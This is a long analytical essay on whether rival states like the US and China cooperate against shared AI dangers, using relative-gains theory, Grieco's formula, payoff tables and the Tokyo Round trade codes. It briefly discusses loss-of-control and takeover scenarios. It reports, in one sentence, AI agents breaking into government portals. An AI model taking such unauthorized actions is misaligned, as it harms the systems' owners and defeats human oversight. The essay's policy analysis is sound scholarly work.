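# Relative gains, free-riding and unequal exposure when rival states face a shared AI danger

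## The question and the ideas it rests on

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with artificial intelligence. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times reports both steps in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and quotes Bessent as saying that the promise had "nothing to do with competition".

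The two leaders describe a similar fear. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Trump, who prefers the name "super intelligence", told reporters that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Within one week, two states that both acknowledge a danger from AI had a promise about military command and a new barrier to trade in AI hardware. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) draws on historical evidence that dialogue and cooperation can continue alongside strategic rivalry. The harder question is why a shared danger leads rivals to one kind of agreement and not another. Scholars of international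 relations have debated the general form of that question since the 1980s, mostly about trade and arms, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

### What states count when they bargain

In this field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them from one another. It does not mean disorder. When two neighbours quarrel over a fence, they can go to court, and the police will make the loser obey. States have no such court or police, so each has to think about what it will do if another breaks its word. Even so, as Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, governments often make mutually useful bargains, by tacit understanding as well as by treaty. Oye wanted to know why this happens in some cases and not in others.

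Suppose the two neighbours run competing shops and are thinking of sharing a delivery van, which would save one shopkeeper 200 dollars a month and the other 500. A party's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. If the first shopkeeper considers only his absolute gain, he says yes, because he would have 200 dollars more each month. If he considers relative gains, he compares what he gets with what his partner gets. He may feel no envy and still mind the difference, because his competitor could spend the extra 300 dollars a month on undercutting his prices.

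Some analysts think that states reason like the second shopkeeper, and often lose a lot by doing so. The Open University's teaching page *Relative gains* applies the idea to China and the United States, which might give up some of their own economic growth if one or both of them considered only relative gains.

A bargain over AI safety can have the same structure. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Suppose two rival states, A and B, are considering a similar exchange of tests for frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A has the better methods, so B would learn more from the exchange, though it would make both safer. The numbers below are invented.

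| | A's gain | B's gain | Value to A, counting only its own gain | Value to A, after subtracting B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

If A counts only its own gain, it signs, because 2 is better than nothing. If it also subtracts the 3 units by which B would come out ahead, the same agreement is worth less to it than no agreement, and it refuses, even though the deal would have made it safer. B would accept on either way of counting, so one party's comparison is enough to prevent the agreement.

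Whether A signs depends on how heavily it weighs the gap. If it subtracts only half, the agreement is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and A still signs, but it refuses once the weight passes two thirds. (This weight, the state's sensitivity to relative gains, is the *k* in a formula by the political scientist Joseph Grieco.) The terms matter too. If they had given each side 3 units, there would have been no gap to subtract. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) includes a similar worry among the barriers to joint work on AI. A state that is in the lead, or that others believe is in the lead, may refuse to cooperate because doing so would improve its rival's capabilities relative to its own.

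Not everybody accepts the distinction. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner to argue that states can divide anything important enough to fight over, and that dividing it produces only relative gains, just as a larger share of a dollar for one person leaves less for the other. On this view, the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed the existing line, was a relative loss for India regardless of any goodwill it created. The argument works well for territory but less well for a danger that would hurt both sides, because India can avoid a disaster without taking anything from China. Still, agreements against a common danger usually involve something to divide as well, since somebody has to pay for the precautions and know-how may pass from one state to the other. Wagner's objection applies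 to that part of the bargain, which is also where a state has most reason to compare its gains with the other's.

Cooperation can also fail through free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one party's enjoyment does not use up. A street lamp is an example, because it shines for everyone who passes and gives the tenth person as much light as the first. A resident free-rides if he lets his neighbours pay for the lamp and then walks home by its light. He isn't comparing his gains with theirs, and he doesn't mind that they enjoy the light too. He would gladly see the lamp go up at their expense, whereas the shopkeeper who worries about relative gains may turn down the van even if somebody offers it to him for nothing.

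Whether AI safety is a public good depends on which part of it is meant. If a laboratory found a dependable way to keep AI systems under their operators' control and published it, every state could use the method, whoever had paid for the research. But as long as A can keep the tests in the table secret, it can exclude B from using them, so B cannot simply wait for them to arrive.

A state's exposure is how much harm it would suffer if the shared danger came about. Its responsibility is how much it, or the firms under its jurisdiction, causes that danger. Suppose two families live beside a river, one on the bank and the other on a hill. In a flood, the family on the bank loses its home and the family on the hill loses only a garden shed, so the first family has far more exposure. But if the family on the hill cut down the trees that used to hold back the rain, it bears most of the responsibility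 for the flood. Exposure and responsibility can also differ with AI. A country whose companies train frontier models contributes to whatever danger those models create, while a country with no such company may contribute next to nothing and suffer just as much.

### What the two schools share

Neorealism and liberal institutionalism, the schools that most shaped this debate, start from similar assumptions despite their disagreement. Neorealism goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* traces Waltz's theory to the assumptions that no higher authority sits above states and that states want above all to survive. From these, Waltz deduced that states will care greatly about their position in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. Liberal institutionalists, most influentially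 Robert Keohane in *After Hegemony* (1984), also assume that states have no authority above them and are just as self-interested. They conclude that such states can still cooperate, and that international institutions, such as a treaty with inspectors or a standing committee of officials, help them do it.

Both schools often illustrate their claims with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and neither can bind the other. In the version in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5 each, though they could have lost only 1 each by cooperating. Over three rounds, each loses 15 if both always defect and 3 if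 both always cooperate.

An institutionalist sees a problem of cheating in those totals. The states would do better over time by cooperating, but each fears that the other will take advantage. An institution can help by supplying information and making promises more believable. A neorealist agrees that cheating is a problem, but adds that a partner who keeps every promise may still gain more from the deal and be stronger later as a result. Joseph Grieco made this complaint in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that institutionalists say they accept anarchy but misunderstand how it holds states back from cooperating.

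The game cannot settle the dispute between the two camps, because its numbers stand for whatever the players care about, and the camps disagree about what states care about. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* credits the political scientist Robert Powell with a version of this criticism, that the two camps were arguing about which preferences to assume but presenting it as an argument about how states behave. The criticism is fair for much of the early debate, and it suggests a more useful question, which is when a state has good reason to mind its partner's gain.

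These ideas lead to three positions on a shared danger. According to the common-threat hypothesis, rivals cooperate when both face a danger greater than the one they pose to each other. In Grieco's view, states keep comparing gains even then. According to the theory of public goods, joint action can fail even without rivalry, because each state hopes another will do the work.

### What counts as a shared AI danger

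A danger counts as shared here if it would harm both rivals, whichever of them set it off. Much of what governments fear from AI does not meet that test. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds four worries that recur across very different political systems: escalating cyberattacks, help for people who want biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion and manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. But a state that uses a model to attack a rival's power stations or flood its voters with propaganda expects to gain from doing so, which makes these attacks part of the existing rivalry, carried on with new tools. Three kinds of danger fit the narrower definition better.

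The most debated of them is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot be reliably stopped. GCSP's article describes the scientific understanding as uncertain but notes that the issue appears in national threat assessments. There have been small-scale warnings. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Veja, says that AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. Such intrusions fall well short of a system that nobody can stop, but they show that harm can spread beyond the developer's country. A severe loss of control might do its first damage there and then reach states that have never trained a frontier model, so very many states could be exposed to a danger for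 which only a few are responsible.

Non-state groups could also misuse AI. A terrorist cell, for example, could use a capable model to design a new pathogen. According to GCSP, almost no government disputes this risk, and in May 2026 Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Which countries are harmed depends on the weapon and on the group's enemies. A contagious disease would cross borders, whereas an attack on one country's electricity grid might leave its rival untouched. A government that thinks it is an unlikely target therefore has less to gain from prevention than one that expects to be attacked, even when both sincerely condemn the attackers.

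An accident between armed forces begins with a machine's mistake and becomes dangerous because of how the other side interprets it. An automated defence system might misjudge a radar signal and fire, or AI-run software might stray into a military network, and the other state would have little time to work out whether the act was deliberate. The Shenzhen promise on human involvement is relevant to this danger, as is an emergency channel that US and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026. According to VOA, the channel is meant to stop AI incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises. It was not yet working by mid-November. The harm from such an accident would fall first on the two rivals, and countries far from the fighting might escape it unless the conflict became nuclear. Neither rival can leave the precautions to a third state, because each controls its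 own weapons and the people who command them.

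## The case that a shared danger overrides who gains more

The best-known academic support for the common-threat hypothesis comes from research on alliances. An older theory held that states ally against the strongest state. In 1985 the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that they ally against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt found that this theory explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than power alone did.

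If Walt is right, a rival becomes an acceptable partner when a greater threat appears. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other before 1941, then fought Germany together until 1945. American supplies strengthened the Soviet Union, which Washington would normally have wanted to avoid, but the Soviet army was using that strength against Germany. The partnership broke down soon after the victory, as Walt noted winning coalitions often do. His theory suggests this happened because, with Germany beaten, each partner was again the other's main worry.

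The common-threat hypothesis fits AI imperfectly because the rivals' own laboratories create the danger. Trucks sent to the Soviet Union hurt Germany, the shared enemy, whereas giving China advanced chips might bring an uncontrollable system closer. The hypothesis therefore gives rivals a better reason to hold back together, or to share safety methods, than to build up each other's AI.

### The argument from total loss

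Some writers on AI make a stronger claim than Walt's. They argue that if a catastrophe would destroy both states, neither would come out ahead, so each should give up almost anything to prevent it. A rival's larger gain can hurt a state, and a lead in AI can benefit it, only if both states survive. If racing makes that unlikely, the lead is worth very little.

In the earlier example, state A refused to exchange safety tests because B would gain 5 units and A only 2. If catastrophe is certain without the exchange, the exchange prevents it, and survival is worth 1,000 units to each state, then A gains 1,002 and B gains 1,005. The gap is still 3, but A has 999 left after subtracting it. A would refuse only if it weighed each unit of B's lead more than 334 times as heavily as a unit of its own gain.

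This result depends on the catastrophe being certain. If the exchange lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one in a thousand, survival would add just 1 unit to each side's gain. A would gain 3 and B would gain 6, so subtracting the gap of 3 would leave A with nothing. Whether the shared danger overrides the gap therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much an agreement would help, as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be.

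### How writers on AI make the argument

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons not to race. Americans who want to race assume that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower the army of the country that built it, if that country lost control. And it would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave its makers very little time to learn how to control it.

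They also warn that a rival that saw the system coming might attack the data centres before the work was finished. If it could steal the research instead, the leader would lose its lead. They add that even a system that obeyed its operators would give those few people so much power that American democracy might not survive.

For these reasons Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. They prefer a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by matching what the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and a smaller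 gap between the payoff when both hold back and the payoff when both race would require more trust.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every mental task. They argue that racing to build it is in nobody's self-interest, including the likely winner's. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change two of its payoffs.

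| What the two states do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Payoffs after the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

They assign a lower payoff to a mutual race because AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. Besides a takeover by AI systems, they list deliberate misuse, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Better technical control would remove only the takeover risk. Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also of little use to a government that feels unable to stop.

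A state has less to gain from racing alone because winning might not let it dominate its rivals. A small lead may not translate into military superiority, and a trailing state can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

After these changes, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. This is true only in the narrow sense that if the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse, so a government that looked only at this table might still race. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. They think that racing would convince the other side that it had to race too, while a state that held back could still use deterrence and verified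 agreements to keep its rival from racing. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Their numbers also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen their case.

American and Chinese writers have made the same point in more political terms. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing because both countries obviously want the human race to survive. In China, Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argues that declaring a winner would clearly not make the shared risks any less real. Chen's article, published in the state-run Global Times, also quotes Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, who objects to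 using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages. The side that is behind can make that objection more easily, because it gives up less by ending the race. The agreement between American and Chinese writers is therefore weaker evidence of a shared fear than it appears.

Brundage and Werner also concede that American and Chinese interests diverge in outcomes between the best and the worst, especially over relative gains and the distribution of power. If so, the common threat covers only the worst outcomes, and governments will keep comparing gains from everything else AI might bring.

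### What a 2% and a 30% risk imply

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), gives formulas for how likely catastrophe must be before restraint is the better choice. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses. Pausing means giving safety the highest priority, so a state that pauses can still win, but without the risk of catastrophe. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from catastrophe relative to it.

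Suppose the two states are equally capable, and each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −10. If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%, based on the formulas for one of the paper's main cases. The table shows one state's expected payoff when racing carries a 2% or a 30% risk of catastrophe.

| What the two states do | Expected payoff to the state at 2% risk | Expected payoff to the state at 30% risk |
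|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.64 | −1.88 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.02 | −2.27 |
| Both race | 0.29 | −2.65 |

To get the 0.64, take the 82% chance of winning and multiply it by the 98% chance that the win is safe, which gives 0.80. Then subtract 0.16 for the small chance of a loss of 10. (In the original formulas a more dangerous race is also a faster one. The table keeps the speed the same, so that only the risk changes.)

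If the risk of losing control is 2%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Between roughly 4% and 14%, the best choice is to do what the rival does, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. At 30%, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so no treaty is needed. Two advisers could therefore agree on how good winning would be and how bad losing control would be, and still give opposite advice because one thinks the risk is 2% and the other 30%.

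Expert opinion doesn't settle which of them is right. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They use 15% in their own calculations. These estimates cover advanced AI in general, but the choice between racing and pausing depends on how much danger the race itself adds, which could be less.

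The two governments may also disagree about the size of the risk. If one believes it is 2% and the other believes it is 30%, the first will race and the second will pause. The sceptical government then has a good chance of winning because its rival has paused, but both remain exposed to the true risk, whatever it is. A shared danger is therefore not enough for cooperation if only one side believes in it. Roussel and colleagues examine differences in capability and leave differences in belief, which may matter more in practice, to future work.

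Defenders of the argument from total loss can reply that a loss of 10 is far too small for the end of both states. On the same assumptions, pausing is the best choice even at a 2% risk, whatever the rival does, once a catastrophe is more than about 85 times as bad as a win is good. This reply is strong for anyone who accepts the higher figure. But it lets a very small and very uncertain probability decide the whole question, and officials who have to justify giving up a visible lead may not be willing to reason that way.

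### Whether governments believe in the danger

Public statements suggest that belief in the danger is real but unsteady. Chen reports that on 13 September 2026 Donald Trump described critics of AI as "very negative forces" who were bringing up scenarios that would not happen, and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for safety measures to keep AI from running out of control, but called losing the American lead a national security threat. By the time of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump sounded more worried. Neither man gave a probability in these remarks, and an official can worry about both the shared danger and losing the lead.

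Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experience of it. They reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People once found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Given the stakes, they think even someone who believes the warnings are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

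Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments increasingly see the danger. They point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in 2023, and to the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration has since promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the trend has not been consistent.

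### Whether losing to a rival is also a total loss

The argument also requires the shared catastrophe to be clearly worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it is not. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and threatening human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it will race to build the system, because 10% is less than 20%, even if it fully believes in the danger to humanity.

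It is not unusual for governments to think this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning similar to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

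Katzke and Futerman reply that governments need not think like Compton to cooperate. The United States and China could each care only about themselves and still prefer that neither builds the system. The 20% in their example depends on how China is likely to behave, which an agreement could change. If inspections brought it below 10%, the same selfish calculation would favour restraint. The reply works as long as Washington believes the inspections, so the difficulty becomes how good the evidence about China is rather than how much governments value survival.

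Some of the catastrophes in this literature are not total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Such an event could leave both governments in place, each rebuilding its army and economy and watching how fast the other recovered. It could also hurt one country much more than the other. Prevention would still be worth a great deal, but the claim that no gap between the two would remain holds only for something close to extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

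### Whether acting together would help

A government could accept all of this and still think an agreement would not make it safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race precisely because AI is dangerous. He wrote that a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of its advantage and spend the time on safety. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was more cautious in September 2026. According to Chen, he called for slower development, but only as far as democratic countries could slow down without losing their lead over China. Both men value a lead because of the danger, which is the reverse of the argument from total loss.

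Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accepts American safety rules or is overthrown with tolerable losses. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration intends to. This is a serious objection to relying on a lead, though it doesn't show that an agreement would work better.

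Katzke and Futerman think each side could detect a secret project because it would need enormous data centres, but they admit that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. An agreement between two governments could then delay the danger but not remove it. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if limits on development failed, because whoever built the system first would know more about how to control it.

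## Grieco's case that states still compare gains

One government would probably learn more than the other even from joint safety research. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states mind such differences even when they have common interests, and he tested the argument in a book on trade, *Cooperation among Nations* (1990, reissued in 2018). He was writing about ordinary bargains, not catastrophes. If he is right about those, a shared danger has to outweigh the good reasons states have for comparing gains.

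### Why catching cheats is not enough

Grieco was answering a revival of liberal theory. In the 1970s, trade disputes and renewed tension between East and West seemed to support the realists, yet governments went on rescheduling debts and negotiating trade rules together. Robert Keohane then tried to show that the realists' pessimism about cooperation did not follow even from their own assumptions. Grieco replied that Keohane and his allies had changed one of those assumptions. In their models, a state wants the best result for itself and is indifferent to what others get. In his notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco quotes Arthur Stein, one of those allies, acknowledging that this was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest".

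The two sides also understood anarchy differently. Grieco stressed that it leaves states without a protector as well as exposed to cheating. In the earlier example of two neighbours quarrelling over a fence, an institutionalist worries that there is no court. Grieco also worries that no police will come if one neighbour burns down the other's house. A state without a protector has to consider how a partner might use its gains in ten years, even if that partner is honest today.

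Grieco therefore called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care about their position relative to others, and mainly about not falling behind. He wrote that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (quoted in Lieshout, 1992, *Neo-institutional realism*). A partner that gains more from a trade agreement could spend the difference on warships, or drive a harder bargain next time because it needs the agreement less.

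The theories also lead to different advice about designing agreements, according to a blog summary of the article, *Grieco, Joseph. "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation"* (2021). Institutionalists prefer a small number of partners because they are easier to negotiate with and police. Grieco preferred a larger number because it makes a lopsided result less likely. When an agreement's benefits spread from one field to another, such as industrial gains that help the armed forces, institutionalists expect states to welcome the extra benefits. Grieco expected states to be more cautious because unequal gains would then matter more. An agreement between the United States and China on frontier models would have two members and concern a technology with civilian and military uses, so its prospects would be poor on both counts under Grieco's theory.

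### The formula

Grieco's formula expresses the calculation that state A made in the earlier exchange of safety tests:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the agreement's value to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is the state's sensitivity to relative gains. If k is zero, only the state's own gain counts, as institutionalists assume. Suppose the state would gain 4, its partner would gain 7, and having no agreement is worth 0.

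| Sensitivity (k) | Calculation | Value to the state (U) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 − 0.5 × 3 | 2.5 | Accept |
| 1 | 4 − 1 × 3 | 1 | Accept |
| 2 | 4 − 2 × 3 | −2 | Refuse |

The state rejects the agreement once k passes 4/3, which is its own gain divided by the gap. Only this ratio matters, so a bigger agreement isn't necessarily more acceptable. If both gains double, to 8 and 14, the gap doubles too and the limit is still 4/3. Adding the same amount to both gains does raise the limit, because the gap stays the same. That is why survival could outweigh the gap in the argument from total loss, where both states valued survival equally.

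When k is high enough, the state no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. At a k of 2, the state in the table prefers no agreement to one that everybody keeps. Grieco calls this "amended Deadlock", according to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, an unsigned study guide. Better inspections would not help, because the state does not want the agreement even if its partner is certain to comply.

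The formula does not quite match Grieco's description of states as defensive, because it adds to a state's utility for being ahead at the same rate as it subtracts for being behind. With a k of 1, a state would rather have 4 units while its partner got nothing (a utility of 8) than have 6 units each (a utility of 6), so it would give up 2 units of its own to get ahead. Grieco did say that gaps in the partner's favour matter more, and a formula that counted only those gaps would fit his words better.

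### What raises and lowers k

Grieco thought that sensitivity to gaps in gains, k, varies between states and that one state may care more about some gaps than others. In his view, k is higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary than when it is an old ally, since an adversary is more likely to use its gains in a fight. It is also higher in matters of security than in matters of economic welfare. A declining state minds a gap more than a rising one does, because it has less margin to lose. Finally, k depends on how easily the partner can convert its gains into capabilities, meaning military strength or influence in later negotiations. Better guidance systems, for example, would add more to a partner's capabilities than cheaper tomatoes would.

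Most of these conditions suggest a high k between the United States and China on AI. They are rivals, both governments treat AI as a matter of security, and a method for making models more capable could soon be useful to an army. The effect of decline is less certain. American officials who fear losing their lead may behave like the leaders of a declining power even while the lead lasts. But k could differ between parts of the same negotiation. It might be higher for a shared training method than for a procedure for telephoning each other after an accident, which gives neither side much that it can convert into power.

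### What a common enemy changes

In 1988 Grieco wrote that k would always be greater than zero, even between allies. A common enemy could make a state less sensitive to its partner's gains, because the partner would probably use them against that enemy. If a common enemy halved k from 2 to 1, the state in the table would accept the agreement it had refused. It would still refuse if its partner stood to gain 9 instead of 7, since 4 − 5 is −1. Grieco's theory therefore implies that states facing a common enemy will cooperate more than they otherwise would, but will still argue over shares and turn down some very unequal agreements that would benefit both.

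Grieco allowed an exception in the 1990 book. In the new wording, which Lieshout quotes in a note, k is above zero in "virtually all" of a state's cooperative relationships, and this probably holds even with allies "except in the face of clear, immediate threats". The exception brings Grieco much closer to the common-threat hypothesis, because it implies that two allies facing an invasion may stop comparing gains until the threat has passed.

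Grieco's exception is less helpful for AI. Loss of control is neither clear nor immediate to a government that puts the risk at 2%, and the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 did limited damage. A much worse incident could change that. But Grieco was writing about allies, whose sensitivity to each other's gains (k) is already low, and the United States and China would start with a higher k. His exception gives some reason to expect that a visible AI emergency would make the two countries less sensitive to each other's gains, but not indifferent to them.

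### The test on trade rules

Grieco tested the theory on rules for international trade. During the Tokyo Round, a series of negotiations that ran from 1973 to 1979, governments agreed on six codes to limit non-tariff barriers, which keep out imports without taxing them. One example is a technical standard that foreign goods cannot easily meet. Governments had turned to these barriers as tariffs came down. Grieco followed the codes from 1980 to 1987. According to the contents page of *Cooperation among Nations*, he examined whether governments complied with the rules, how they settled disputes and whether they built further rules.

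Grieco chose a hard case for his own theory. The United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, were rich trading partners, and most EC members were US military allies against the Soviet Union, so by Grieco's own list k should have been low. The same governments were also dealing with one another over the same years and under the same trading system. If some codes worked and others didn't, the reason had to be something that differed between the codes.

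The results come from Knowt's summary, which splits the subsidies code into two parts because their outcomes were so different. A countervailing duty is an extra charge that an importing country puts on subsidised goods.

| Code or part of a code | Effectiveness | Explanation in Knowt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | High | The EC was satisfied with its relative gains |
| Import licensing | High | None given |
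| Countervailing duties | High | The EC was satisfied with its relative gains |
| Technical barriers to trade | Intermediate | The EC thought the code favoured the American system of setting standards |
| Anti-dumping | Intermediate | The US and the EC cooperated well, but three other members blocked a tighter rule |
| Government procurement | Intermediate | The EC feared that the US would gain more access than it gave |
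| Subsidies | Low | The EC saw American gains as its own direct losses |

The code on technical barriers somewhat resembles an exchange of AI tests, because the United States and the EC quarrelled partly over whether each should accept the other's test data. They also disagreed about rules on how goods are made, as opposed to rules on the finished product. American standards came from a mix of federal and private bodies, and European ones from more centralised public systems. The EC thought the code suited the American system better, so it read its own obligations as narrowly as possible.

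The EC refused to extend the government procurement code to state-owned companies. Europe had more of them than the United States, so American exporters would have gained many new customers and European exporters few. The EC also refused to count value-added tax when calculating a contract's value. Its members charged the tax at different rates, so counting it would have opened some of their markets more than others. In the tax dispute, the EC's members were comparing burdens among themselves, which is hard to reconcile with treating the EC as a single state facing a rival.

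The anti-dumping code deals with exports sold at unfairly low prices. Its main failure was to leave open a loophole for countries that set a floor price and acted against imports below it. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close the loophole because it would have let the United States and the EC keep their existing systems while forbidding others to create new ones. They preferred weak rules for everybody to strict rules that privileged the two largest traders. A government may object for the same reason to AI rules that protect the position of whoever already has frontier models, as Xin Qiang of Fudan University did in the remarks quoted earlier.

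Grieco also compared his explanation with four conditions that institutionalists expect to favour cooperation. According to Knowt, those conditions did not predict which codes would succeed.

| Condition that should help | What happened |
|---|---|
| Partners meet often | The committees on subsidies and procurement were the most active, but their codes were among the least effective |
| Few partners take part | Procurement had the fewest members and only mixed success |
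| Members are advanced democracies | The subsidies code had as many as the successful customs code |
| Each side gains in absolute terms | The EC gained a great deal under the codes on procurement and technical barriers but still resisted closer cooperation |

The last row is Grieco's best evidence. A state that counted only its own gains should have wanted more of an arrangement that was already benefiting it. The first row is weaker, since committees may meet more often because their members are quarrelling. The failure of the subsidies code doesn't help us choose between the theories. If the EC expected to lose outright from stricter rules on farm subsidies, it had a reason to refuse them whether or not it compared its position with others'.

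Even where the EC was gaining, other explanations are possible. A government that holds out for better access to American markets may only want a larger share for itself, and European officials may have been protecting farmers and state companies with influence at home. Grieco's theory requires a more specific motive, the fear of what a partner will later do with its advantage. The worries in Knowt's account are about exports, foreign currency and producers' incomes, and do not seem to include a fear that the United States would use its trade gains against Europe.

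The test is also limited as evidence about a shared danger. The Americans and Western Europeans compared gains while facing a common enemy, which counts against any claim that a common enemy ends such comparisons everywhere. But the trade codes had nothing to do with defence against the Soviet Union. The same governments might have cared far less about who gained more from an anti-tank missile, so the trade evidence does not show how they would have bargained over defence.

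### Whether people compare gains

Experiments offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can vary who gains what and see whether people's choices change. In laboratory games in the late 1950s and early 1960s, Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues found that people often behaved as if they were trying to beat the other player, even when each would have gained most by cooperating.

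People do not always compare gains, though. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that how much people care about relative gains depends on their own beliefs, the opponent and the situation. The finding about opponents fits Grieco's claim that k is higher towards an adversary. But Rousseau also found that people often followed other rules, such as dividing gains fairly. Somebody who wants a fair division minds being ahead as well as behind, which Grieco's formula does not account for.

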